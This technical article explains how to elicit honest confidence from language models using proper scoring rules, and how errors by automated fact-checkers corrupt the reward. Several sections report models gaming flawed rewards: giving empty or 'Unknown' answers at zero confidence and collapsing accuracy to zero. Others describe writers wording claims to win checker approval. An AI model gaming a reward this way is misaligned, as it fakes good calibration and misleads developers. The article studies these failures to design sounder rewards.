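# Eliciting honest confidence from language models when the grader's labels are unreliable

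## Honest confidence, scoring rules and noisy labels: the basic ideas

Confidence elicitation means getting a forecaster to state an honest probability. For a language model, this is the probability that its own answer, or a sentence within it, is correct. Models write false sentences as fluently as true ones, so trustworthy probabilities would show readers which sentences to check first. Developers can train a model to state such probabilities by rewarding good ones. But calculating the reward requires a label of right or wrong for every claim, and these labels often come from automated checkers, which make mistakes.

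Suppose a model writes a short biography of a nineteenth-century botanist and gives a probability for each claim: born in 1821 (0.95), studied in Leipzig (0.6), died of typhoid (0.3). A second program, the checker, looks up each claim and marks it correct or incorrect. The model's reward depends on how well its probabilities fit these marks. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a similar system in *LoVeC*. Their model adds a score from 0 to 10 to every sentence of a long answer, and a fact-checking model grades each sentence using supporting evidence.

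### Truth, belief, report and label

Each claim in the biography has four quantities. The truth, y, is 1 if the claim is correct and 0 if it is not. The belief, p, is the probability that the claim is correct, given the model's own information. The confidence report, q, is the number the model writes. The checker label, z, is 1 if the checker marks the claim as correct and 0 otherwise. All four can differ for a single claim. For example, the botanist may have studied in Leipzig (y = 1), while the model's information supports a probability of 0.8 (p = 0.8), the model writes 0.6 (q = 0.6), and the checker finds no record and marks the claim incorrect (z = 0).

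The belief p measures the model's uncertainty about whether its answer is correct. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in a footnote to *Beyond Binary Rewards* that once the model has written its answer, the objective probability of correctness is 0 or 1, but a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain which. Nobody can observe p directly. A developer sees the stated confidence q, which may partly reflect the wording of the prompt or the model's habit of following instructions. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) concede that their own measurements of stated confidence have this limitation.

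Truth and label are even easier to confuse, because most training set-ups provide only the label. Zhang and colleagues call their fact-checking model an "oracle" and its grades "ground truth". *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) uses separate symbols for the truth and the label, a distinction that matters when the checker makes mistakes.

### Honesty and calibration

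A report is honest when q = p. In this technical sense, a model that reports 0.6 when its information supports 0.8 is not being honest, whatever the reason. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often claims stated with that confidence are true. It can be seen only over many reports, whereas honesty is a property of each one. For example, a model that assigns 0.8 to a thousand claims is calibrated at 0.8 if about 800 of them are true.

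A model can be calibrated without being honest. Suppose a batch of biographies contains a hundred claims, and the model's information supports a probability of 0.95 for sixty of them and 0.45 for the other forty. About 57 of the first group and 18 of the second will turn out true, 75 in all. An honest model writes 0.95 on each claim in the first group and 0.45 on each claim in the second. Another model with the same information writes 0.75 on every claim. It is perfectly calibrated because three quarters of the claims are true, but its probabilities don't show a reader which claims to doubt. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day. This forecaster is calibrated, but more refined forecasts let people fit their decisions to their own needs.

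A model that honestly reports the probability p that its information supports is also calibrated, because about 80% of the claims with p = 0.8 are true. Miscalibrated reports can still carry information. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) gives the example of a forecaster who assigns high probabilities to unlikely events and low probabilities to likely ones. A reader who noticed the reversal could correct for it, whereas a model that reports 0.75 for every claim gives the reader no way to tell which claims are more likely to be true.

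### Rewards that make honesty the best policy

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a probability report and an outcome into a reward. It is proper if reporting one's actual belief about the outcome being scored maximizes the expected reward. The idea comes from meteorology. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Glenn Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", in 1950, and John McCarthy first stated the general concept clearly in 1956.

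Brier's rule uses the squared gap between report and outcome. As a reward it is -(q - y)²: zero for a perfect report, -1 for complete confidence in the wrong direction. With probability p the claim is true and the model receives -(1 - q)²; with probability 1 - p it is false and the model receives -q². The expected reward E(q) is therefore

E(q) = -p(1 - q)² - (1 - p)q²

E(q) = -q² + 2pq - p

E(q) = -(q - p)² - p(1 - p)

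The second term in the last line does not contain q, so the report cannot change it. The first term is zero when q = p and negative otherwise. The model therefore gets its highest expected score only by reporting its belief p, and any other report lowers the expected score by the square of its distance from p. For example, a model that believes 0.7 but reports 0.9 loses 0.04 on average.

The Brier score also separates the two models in the example of the hundred claims. The honest model averages -0.1275 per claim, and the model that reports 0.75 for every claim averages -0.1875. Waghmare and Ziegel treat scores as penalties, as much of the literature does, so lower is better. They express the average penalty as miscalibration minus discrimination (how far the reports sort likely claims from unlikely ones) plus the uncertainty of the subject itself. Both models have zero miscalibration and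 the same uncertainty, 0.1875, so the 0.06 difference between their scores comes from the honest model's discrimination.

Because the Brier score mixes these parts, a good score does not necessarily mean good calibration. In a study by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, 15 models, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude Opus, answered 200 multiple-choice questions and gave a probability with each answer. Guessing at random among four options and reporting an honest 25% confidence has an expected penalty of 0.1875. Five of the models did worse than that, which is good evidence that their confidence was badly misplaced. The researchers also found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but this finding is weaker because it compares Brier scores, which also reward knowing more answers, and both models score 0.103 to three decimal places.

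The other standard rule is the logarithmic score, which gives a reward of ln q if the claim is true and ln(1 - q) if it is false. The expected reward is p ln q + (1 - p) ln(1 - q). Its slope, p/q - (1 - p)/(1 - q), is zero only at q = p, so this rule is proper too. It penalizes confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does. A model that reports 0.99 on a false claim loses 0.98 under the Brier score and about 4.6 under the logarithmic score. At 0.999 the losses are 0.998 and 6.9, and at 1 the logarithmic loss is infinite. Damani and colleagues trained language models with the Brier score, and Zhang and colleagues used a version of the logarithmic score.

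It is easy to choose an improper reward by accident. The most natural-looking reward is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, which is q if the claim is true and 1 - q if it is false. If the model believes the claim with probability p, its expected reward is pq + (1 - p)(1 - q) = (1 - p) + (2p - 1)q. This is linear in q, so the best report is 1 if p is above one half and 0 if p is below one half. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of a weather forecaster who thinks tomorrow will be sunny with probability 70%, cloudy with 20% and rainy with 10%. Under this linear rule, an honest forecast scores 0.54 on average, while forecasting sunshine with certainty scores 0.70.

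The zero-one score fails more mildly, because it checks only whether the report falls on the right side of one half. An honest report maximizes the expected score, but so does any other number on the same side, so a model with a belief of 0.55 can report 0.99 without lowering its expected score. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) therefore classes the rule as proper but not strictly proper. Neyman uses "proper" only for rules under which honesty is the single best report. This definition is more useful because the weaker one also includes a rule that gives every report a score of zero.

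### When the checker errs

A checker can go wrong in two ways. The false-acceptance rate, f+, is the probability that it marks a false claim as correct. The false-rejection rate, f-, is the probability that it marks a true claim as incorrect. A single number combines them:

J = 1 - f+ - f-

J, which statisticians call Youden's index, is the share of true claims that the checker accepts minus the share of false claims that it accepts. If f+ is 0.2 and f- is 0.1, the checker accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so J is 0.7. A perfect checker has J = 1. At J = 0 the checker accepts true and false claims equally often, and Liu and Chen prove that the label is statistically independent of the truth in exactly this case. When J is negative, the checker accepts false claims more often than true ones.

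J is more informative than plain accuracy. A checker that accepts everything is right on 75% of the hundred claims above, because 75 of them are true, but its false-acceptance rate is 1, its J is 0 and its labels are useless. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) found that the sign of J also determines the direction of training when a model is rewarded for answers a checker accepts. In the paper's mathematical model, correct answers become more common when J is positive, there is no systematic change when J is zero, and wrong answers come to dominate when J is negative. Experiments on Python programming tasks with artificially corrupted rewards showed the same turning point. This result concerns the accuracy of answers. The honesty of a stated probability can suffer even when J is well above zero, as later sections show.

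Their analysis also assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) call such errors random and distinguish them from systematic errors, which depend on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. The same distinction applies to confidence reports, where the systematic errors are claim-dependent, meaning that their rate varies with the content or wording of the claim. For example, a checker that relies on one encyclopedia will reject true claims about people the encyclopedia omits and will always accept claims that repeat its misprints.

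Average error rates don't show this difference. Imagine two checkers that both have a false-acceptance rate of 0.2 on today's biographies. The first accepts each false claim with probability 0.2. The second accepts every false claim that contains an exact date and no others, and a fifth of the false claims contain one. If the model starts putting exact dates into all its claims, the first checker's rate stays at 0.2 and the second's rises to 1. With claim-dependent errors, each claim has its own probability a that the checker marks it correct, and f+ and f- depend on both the checker and the claims it receives. The size of these rates in practice has to be measured.

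### What "strategic" means for a trained model

The theory of scoring rules was developed around human experts, who can read the rule and choose the report they expect to score best. A language model in training does not have to do either. In the procedure that Rad and colleagues analyse, the model produces a group of answers to one prompt, a program scores them, and the training algorithm makes answers that scored above the group's average more probable and the rest less probable. The equations for this process have the same form as biologists' equations for natural selection, with reward in place of fitness.

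The same process acts on confidence reports. Take all the claims for which the model's information supports the same probability p, so that a share p of them is true. If the Brier score uses the true labels, outputs that state q on these claims score -(q - p)² - p(1 - p) on average. Outputs with q closer to p score higher, and training makes them more common. The proof for a human forecaster still holds, with the forecaster's expectation replaced by an average over the training data. But if a flaw in the reward gives some other report a higher score, training makes that report more common just as effectively. As Gupta and Joshi put it, reinforcement learning (training by reward) optimises what the checker rewards and not what its designer meant it to reward.

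A strategic learner is a model whose training moves it towards whatever raises the reward, whether or not it intends to deceive. It may never reach the behaviour that earns the most reward. Selection can only amplify answers the model already produces occasionally, and in Rad and colleagues' equations a kind of answer that starts with probability zero stays there. Training also often stops well short of the optimum. A proof that a dishonest report earns the most reward therefore identifies a pressure on the model, but only an experiment can show how much that pressure changes a particular model's reports.

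### The premise behind proper scoring

Every proof of properness above assumed that the outcome in the formula is the truth and that the reporter cannot influence it. Both assumptions are reasonable for a weather forecast, because the rain gauge is accurate enough and the forecast does not affect the weather. McCarthy stated the second assumption explicitly in 1956. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) quote his passage in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, then show that the classical rules generally fail without that assumption. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) similarly show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that when a prediction can affect its own outcome, the report with the highest expected score generally differs from the forecaster's belief.

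Under the Brier score, an honest report of belief p has an expected reward of -p(1 - p), which is -0.21 at p = 0.7 and rises to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. A forecaster that can influence the event can therefore increase its expected reward by making either outcome more certain. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, shows that strictly proper rules do not deter this kind of manipulation.

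The biography violates both parts of the premise. The score uses the checker's label z in place of the truth, and the label is sometimes wrong. The model also writes the claims, not only the probabilities, so it can influence the labels through what it asserts and how it words it.

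## Training language models to state their confidence

Most methods for training honest confidence assume the checker is correct, so that the label equals the truth (z = y). Under this assumption, a proper scoring rule can teach a model to report its uncertainty, with two complications. The model chooses its answer as well as its confidence, and training can stall long before the model reports its confidence honestly.

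These studies mostly measure success by expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. A model that states 0.9 on every answer and gets half of them right has an ECE of 0.4. A model that states 0.75 on every answer has an ECE of zero if 75% of them are right, even though its confidence doesn't help separate correct answers from wrong ones. Many studies therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random gives an AUROC of about 0.5, and ranking every correct answer above every wrong one gives 1.

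### RLCR: one reward for the answer and the confidence

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. For each question, the model writes out its reasoning, an answer, a short analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence between 0 and 1. A program compares the answer with the dataset's reference answer and sets y to 1 or 0. The reward is correctness plus the Brier score:

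R = y - (q - y)²

A correct answer stated with 0.9 confidence scores 0.99. A wrong answer scores -0.81 at 0.9 confidence but only -0.04 at 0.2. Training compares 32 attempts at each question.

The main experiment used the open model Qwen2.5-7B and 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions each require facts from two paragraphs. The researchers deleted one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to doubt its answer. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly. The untrained model answered 39.7% of the test questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.53. Training on correctness alone raised accuracy to 63.0% and lowered ECE to 0.37, but almost all the model's stated confidences were between 0.9 and 1. RLCR reached nearly the same accuracy, 62.1%, with an ECE of 0.03.

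On mathematics problems, ECE was 0.39 before training, 0.26 after training on correctness alone and 0.10 after RLCR. The program math-verify supplied the labels. Damani and colleagues kept only problems with numerical answers, because grading errors on other problems can make training unstable.

The reward accounts for most of the improvement. Prompting alone, which asked the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty, reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The benefit of RLCR was smaller on six other datasets, where the model trained with it on HotpotQA had an average ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.40 for the untrained model. A language model, Llama-3.1-8B, judged the answers on four of those six.

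### Why the reward needs a correctness term

A language model chooses the answer it states its confidence in, and each possible answer has its own probability p of being correct. If the Brier score is the only reward, the highest average reward the model can get for a given answer is -p(1 - p), which it gets by stating p as its confidence. This reward reaches its maximum of zero when p is either 1 or 0, so the model can get a higher reward by switching to a different answer, even one that is certain to be wrong.

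A model rewarded only by the Brier score can collect the maximum on any question by giving an answer that is surely wrong and stating 0% confidence. A real attempt would often have a lower expected score, because for many questions the model can't be sure that any answer is right. Asked where the botanist studied, for example, it can do better by writing "on the moon" with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues saw this behavior when they took a model already trained for accuracy and trained it further with the Brier score alone. It began to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so its accuracy fell to zero and its calibration became perfect.

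Adding one point for a correct answer adds p to the expected reward:

p - p(1 - p) = p²

With a one-point bonus for a correct answer, the expected reward rises steadily with p, so the model does best by giving its likeliest answer and reporting that answer's probability. If the bonus is λ points instead, the expected reward is λp - p(1 - p), which has slope λ - 1 + 2p. For any λ below 1, the slope is negative near p = 0, and the model gains by replacing an unlikely answer with an even less likely one. One point is therefore the smallest bonus that always favours the likelier answer.

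With the logarithmic score, no finite bonus is enough, because the penalty for a confident error has no limit. With a bonus of one point, the honest payoff is

p + p ln p + (1 - p) ln(1 - p)

Its slope, 1 + ln(p/(1 - p)), is negative when p is below about 0.27. The table gives the average reward for an honest report under four reward functions.

| Probability that the answer is correct | Brier score alone | Correctness + Brier | Correctness + twice Brier | Correctness + log score |
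|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | -0.19 | 0.06 | -0.13 | -0.31 |
| 0.5 | -0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | -0.19 |
| 0.75 | -0.19 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last column, an answer that is certain to be wrong scores 0, and an answer with a 50% chance of being right scores -0.19. An honest attempt scores better than a certainly wrong answer only when p exceeds about 0.65.

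Damani and colleagues tested the logarithmic reward on a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one or, if unsure, write -1 with zero confidence. With the logarithmic reward it wrote -1 almost every time, whereas with the Brier reward it kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time. The logarithmic reward did not cause this collapse into abstaining on HotpotQA, where the model reached 59.5% accuracy with an ECE of 0.07.

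Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) provided more evidence of such gaming in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They trained small open models with many combinations of correctness and confidence rewards, including those in the last two columns of the table. Their theory takes the correct answers to each question as given, and they list grading errors as a limitation. On a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on correctness alone correctly answered 62.7% of the easiest questions and 21.0% of the hardest. Doubling the Brier term reduced these figures to 53.0% and 9.6%, and the logarithmic reward reduced them to 20.2% and 2.0%. The relative losses were largest on the hardest questions, as the theory predicts, because that is where an answer certain to be wrong most often has the higher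 expected reward. The model sometimes wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With the ordinary Brier term, the model was about as accurate as with correctness-only training.

Both flawed rewards drove accuracy to about zero on DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems. On BigMath, another set, doubling the Brier term did almost no damage, even on hard problems that the model solved only a third of the time, so a reward that can be gamed does not always lead to gaming. Tan and colleagues also fixed the logarithmic reward by shrinking the logarithmic term to about a fifth of its size. This moves the turning point from p = 0.27 to p = 1/203, and accuracy stayed at the level of correctness-only training.

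### Training the confidence and leaving the answer alone

A developer can also avoid the problem by not rewarding the model for its choice of answer. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) splits each training step in two. The model first answers the question. That answer then becomes part of the prompt, and the model writes a confidence from 0 to 10. The reward acts only on this number, so the logarithmic score cannot lower accuracy by rewarding worse answers. The method moves reports of exactly 0 or 10 slightly inwards to avoid infinite penalties.

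Training Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, lowered ECE from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. On QAMPARI, whose questions each have several correct answers, ECE fell from 0.532 to 0.082. An answer was labeled correct if its word overlap with a reference answer, measured by the F1 score, exceeded 0.5, so "John Adams" would be labeled correct when the reference answer is "John Quincy Adams".

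The training transferred unevenly to multiple-choice questions, which Bani-Harouni and colleagues graded by exact match. On medical questions, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On common-sense questions, ECE did not improve (0.282 before and 0.293 after), although the model became better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary supervised training instead of reinforcement learning. Just before a language model writes its confidence, it has a probability for each number it might write. ConfTuner takes these probabilities for 0% to 100%, calculates the squared error each number would incur, and adds up the errors weighted by the probabilities. Training reduces this total, which Li and colleagues prove is smallest when the model puts all its probability on the percentage closest to its true chance of being correct.

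Each label marks whether the model's answer to a HotpotQA question is correct, and the method treats it as ground truth. Expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA fell from 0.480 to 0.041 for a Llama model and from 0.677 to 0.103 for a Mistral model, but only from 0.631 to 0.421 for a Qwen model. Training with the same proper scoring rule left the Llama model well calibrated but the Qwen model badly overconfident.

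### Long texts

No dataset has a reference answer for every sentence a model might write in a biography, so Zhang and colleagues use a fact-checking model in LoVeC. It grades sentences from 0 to 10 using web pages or Wikipedia articles. The reward is the average logarithmic score over the sentences, plus a small bonus for factual accuracy.

In the reinforcement-learning version, a frozen copy of the model does the grading, because calling a stronger model throughout training would cost too much. In a second version, GPT-4o grades texts in advance, and the model is then trained on pairs of outputs that have identical sentences but different confidence scores. One output in each pair has GPT-4o's grades as its scores, and the other has random wrong scores.

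GPT-4o also supplied the labels for the final evaluation. After reinforcement learning, Llama-3-8B's calibration error on biographies, measured by a variant of ECE for graded labels, fell from 0.241 to 0.042 when it scored a fixed text and to 0.111 when it scored its own writing. On the dataset used for training, calibration error started low, at 0.060, and rose slightly to 0.082 on the model's own writing. However, the model became better at assigning higher confidence to more accurate text, as the rank correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.09 to 0.63.

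Two people checked 312 of GPT-4o's grades, and the rank correlation between GPT-4o's grades and the average of theirs was 0.88. That is good evidence that GPT-4o ranks sentences much as people do, but the correlation would be the same if its grades were uniformly too generous. The check also doesn't show how well the frozen copy grades.

A model could game LoVeC's reward in the same kind of way as the logarithmic reward in the table. In the published code, a sentence that is certain to be false earns 31.6 points if the model gives it a confidence of 0, while a sentence with a 50% chance of being true earns an average of 27.7 if the model states its confidence honestly. The accuracy bonus of at most 1.5 points is too small to make up the difference. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of gaming and found none, since the trained models' texts were about as long and as accurate as before.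 A penalty for drifting from the original model may have helped prevent it.

The code also raises each sentence's score to the power 1.5 to widen the gap between good and bad outputs. This makes the rule improper, because the best report for a belief of 0.7 becomes about 0.72. On an eleven-point scale the best choice is still 7, so the distortion hardly matters here.

In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) applied the RLCR recipe to long texts with less success. Their labels came from VeriScore, a program that checks claims against retrieved evidence. Each claim scored a point if correct, plus a Brier term, and the model's reward was the sum of its claims' scores. Factual accuracy on one benchmark rose from 78.1% to 83.9%, but ECE barely changed (0.157 to 0.154), and about 95% of stated confidences were above 0.9 after training.

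Liu and Wang give two reasons. First, as the model improves, most of its claims are correct, so stating high confidence nearly always earns a good reward. Second, two attempts at the same biography contain different claims, so the difference in their rewards depends mainly on how many claims are true and very little on how well the stated confidences match the claims' accuracy. The second reason may also explain why LoVeC did better, because its accuracy bonus is only a small part of the reward.

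Summing the rewards for individual claims also encourages the model to pad its answer with extra claims. Liu and Wang add 1 to each claim's Brier term to keep it positive, and subtract a penalty per claim, 0.6 in their main experiments. With honest confidence, the reward for a claim is then p² + 0.4, so even a claim that is certainly false, given a confidence of 0%, adds 0.4 to the total. Such a constant is harmless when every question gets exactly one answer, but it matters when the model decides how many claims to make.

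Liu and Wang's remedy is to train confidence first, on pairs of outputs that make the same claims with different confidences, and then train accuracy with a reward that does not act on the confidence numbers. This raised AUROC on the benchmark to 0.667, compared with 0.620 for the best comparable joint training, and lowered ECE to 0.136. On biographies, however, ECE was 0.189, worse than the 0.124 they obtained from the untrained model's word probabilities.

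### Why a proper reward may not be enough

A training algorithm can reward only the confidences that a model produces. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sampled answers from three recent open models and found that fewer than 5% of stated confidences were below 0.5. Even wrong answers mostly came with high confidence. Training one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with RLCR lowered ECE but did not improve AUROC. The model shifted between a few high values until its average confidence about matched its accuracy. An automated verifier supplied the labels by comparing answers with known solutions.

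The mathematics explains why the range stays narrow. Suppose the model writes the confidence c with probability π, that c earns an expected reward u, and that the average reward over all the confidences it might write is U. The push that training gives to c is

π(u - U)

Suppose a model gets a set of questions right half the time, and states a confidence of 0.95 on 99% of its answers and 0.5 on the other 1%. The honest report, 0.5, scores -0.25 on average and 0.95 scores about -0.45, yet the push towards 0.5 is only 0.002. If the model stated the two numbers equally often, the push would be about 25 times as large.

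Wang and colleagues therefore widen the model's range of confidence before reinforcement learning starts. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own label (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If 60% of the answers to a question are correct, the correct ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, so the average over all the answers is still 0.6. They then train the model on equal numbers of examples for each target value. This reduced RLCR's ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general reasoning, and four other methods also improved on average. A narrow starting range might also explain why, in the original RLCR paper, ECE on HotpotQA fell to 0.03 for Qwen2.5-7B but only to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

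The choice among proper rewards also matters because they differ in how heavily they penalize overstating and understating confidence. Under the Brier score, an error of 0.2 in either direction lowers the expected reward by 0.04. One of Tan and colleagues' alternatives gives a reward of q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 - q) for a wrong one. Honesty is still the best report, but at a belief of 0.7, overstating by 0.2 lowers the expected reward by 0.13, while understating by 0.2 lowers it by 0.05. A model that never quite reaches the optimum will tend to end up understating, where the loss is smaller. In the experiments, rewards that penalize overstatement more generally produced less overconfident models. They can also reduce accuracy. On DeepMath, the q + ln(1 - q) reward cut accuracy on the easiest problems from 53% to 33%, although in theory it gives no reason to answer badly.

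Finally, a correct label can still provide very little information. *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, Reddy and Chopra, 2026) trained a model to estimate a team's chance of winning during American football games, with the actual result as the label. Suppose the true chance is 0.7. Reporting 0.7 instead of 0.6 earns 0.07 more if the team wins and 0.13 less if it loses. The average advantage of reporting 0.7 is only 0.01, and the 30% of games that the team loses favor the wrong estimate.

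Training on the results of single games failed, partly because of this noise and partly because the reward corrupted the model's written reasoning. Singh and colleagues replaced each result with the share of past games won from a similar position, and stopped applying the reward to the reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way was as well calibrated as the betting market. The method needs many comparable cases, which are available for football games but not for a claim about where one botanist studied.

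## How automated fact-checkers go wrong

Most programs that check long texts follow a design that FActScore introduced in 2023 for biographies. SAFE and VeriScore extended it to other subjects in 2024. The program splits a text into claims, searches for evidence on each claim, and has a language model decide whether the evidence supports it. An error at any of these steps can lead to a wrong label.

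### One claim through the pipeline

Suppose the botanist's biography contains the sentence "He studied in Leipzig, where he later died of typhoid." A language model first splits this into three claims: he studied in Leipzig, he died in Leipzig, and he died of typhoid. A search for "he" won't identify the botanist, so the program must also replace the pronoun with his name. SAFE does this in a separate step and then discards claims it classifies as irrelevant to the question, which can remove claims worth checking. VeriScore uses the neighbouring sentences as context while extracting claims, and tries to keep only claims that evidence could verify.

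Claim extraction gives unstable results. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) scored the same texts twice with VeriScore and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half. Two of the researchers also read 300 extracted claims and agreed that 24 were not claims. Audits usually start from the extracted claims, so they can easily miss claims that the program dropped. *GANDR* (2026) notes this limit in its own test, which compares a checker of legal claims with two law-trained annotators. In a confidence reward, a dropped claim leaves a stated probability without a label, and a badly split claim can give a stated probability the label of a different claim.

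The program then searches for evidence that the botanist studied in Leipzig. If the only record is an enrolment register that nobody has put online, the search finds nothing useful and VeriScore marks the claim as unsupported, the same label it gives to a false claim. The result also depends heavily on the source. When Amatya and colleagues checked biography claims against only the subject's Wikipedia article, the article supported about two fifths of the claims that web results had supported. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), replacing the retrieved evidence with the correct evidence raised language models' accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points.

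Finally, a language model reads the claim and the evidence. It may accept the claim because a web page mentions the botanist and Leipzig together, even though the page says only that he lectured there. It may also reject the claim because the page says he took his degree at "the Saxon university" without naming the city.

Often the evidence neither confirms nor contradicts a claim, and the label then depends on a convention. VeriScore counts such claims as unsupported. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) instead told their fact-checkers to mark a claim "false" only if the evidence clearly contradicts it, and "true" otherwise. The claim about the botanist's studies would get z = 0 from VeriScore and z = 1 under the NewsBench rule.

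### Wrong labels and real disagreements

Measuring a checker's error rates requires correct labels, but the people who supply those labels make mistakes too. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. Each example pairs a statement with a document and has a human label for whether the document supports the statement. The researchers ran four language models on every example and selected the roughly 40% in which at least one model contradicted the label. Three model judges then rated the reasoning behind the contradicting verdicts for completeness, coherence and soundness, and 344 examples passed all three. Two people read each of these examples, spending about four minutes on each, and reviewed many of the cases on which they disagreed.

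The reviewers found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of all the examples), 159 ambiguous examples (9.1%) and only 68 cases in which the model was mistaken. The true numbers of wrong and ambiguous labels are probably higher, because nobody reread the examples on which all four models agreed with the label.

Bad labels can make a checker look worse than it is. OpenAI's model o1 scored 72.7 out of 100 on the original examples and 85.4 after Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples. The same changes moved MiniCheck, a small model built for fact-checking, from second to fifth place among nine checkers. But the corrected scores may be somewhat too high. Seo and colleagues started their search for bad labels from examples where the models disagreed with the annotators, so they could not find cases where both made the same mistake.

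The ambiguous examples raise a different problem from the wrong labels. There is one correct answer to how the botanist died, even if it is hard to find, and a checker that gets it wrong has made an error. But if the biography calls him "the founder of modern moss taxonomy", informed people can read the same evidence and disagree about whether that is correct. In Seo and colleagues' collection, the most common causes of ambiguity were documents with incomplete or indirect information (38%) and wording with several reasonable readings (30%). For such claims, neither the error rates f+ and f- nor a probability of being correct has any meaning until somebody sets a standard for "correct".

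People may disagree about a claim because some of them missed the evidence, so disagreement alone does not show that the claim is contested. *DeepFact* (Huang, 2026) tested PhD-level specialists on verifiable claims from AI-written research reports. Working alone, the specialists labelled only 60.8% of the claims correctly, even though the answers were available. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after four rounds in which checkers could challenge a label with evidence and an auditor ruled on the dispute.

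### Which way checkers err

Checkers that use fixed rules to compare an answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi surveyed, rule-based checkers of mathematics were right at least 99% of the time when they accepted an answer. But they accepted only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average, and only 35% to 58% on general-science questions. Many of the mistakes come from differences in notation, such as an answer of 0.5 when the reference is 1/2.

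Language models that act as judges mostly err by accepting wrong answers. One exception is AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to grade mathematics, which rejected 39.2% of correct answers and accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones. Fixed rules can also be too lenient. For example, programmers' tests often accept faulty code because they try too few cases. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker tends to wrongly accept or wrongly reject depends more on what it tests and who built it than on its type.

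*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five checkers on 11 datasets that pair each claim with a document, so the checkers did not have to search for evidence. On answers to experts' questions, GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of supported claims and rejected 53% of unsupported ones. The table compares these results with three from the survey.

| Checker and task | f+ | f- | J |
|---|---|---|---|
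| Rule-based checker, mathematics (MATH-500) | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Language-model judge, mathematics (MATH-500) | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, mathematics with artificially corrupted answers | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4-turbo, answers to experts' questions (ExpertQA) | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a much smaller checker, had nearly the reverse of GPT-4-turbo's error rates on the same claims, so the two had about the same J. Their balanced accuracy, which rankings of checkers usually report, was also about the same because it equals (1 + J)/2. It therefore doesn't show which kind of error each checker makes more often.

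Checkers with similar accuracy can differ in their estimates of how often a system is wrong. On summaries of media interviews, all five checkers had a balanced accuracy between 68% and 72%. Yet GPT-4-turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims in a system's summaries by up to 12.9 percentage points, while two other checkers overestimated it. When Godbole and Jia counted a summary as faulty if any of its claims was unsupported, GPT-4-turbo's underestimate reached 29.8 points.

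Recent measurements on open-ended text also show high rates of false acceptance. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how many unsupported claims each checker accepted in a set of long answers with human labels. FActScore accepted 47%, VeriScore 50% and SAFE 66%. Claude Opus 4.8, judging from memory, accepted 42%. The paper's own checker, trained to search when it is unsure, accepted the fewest, at 36%. Some unsupported claims may be true, so these figures could overstate f+.

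SAFE had seemed much better when it first appeared. According to *MAD-Fact* (2025), it agreed with crowdworkers on 72% of claims and was judged right in 76 of 100 sampled disagreements. But when most claims are true, overall agreement, like accuracy, can be high even if the checker accepts a large share of the false claims.

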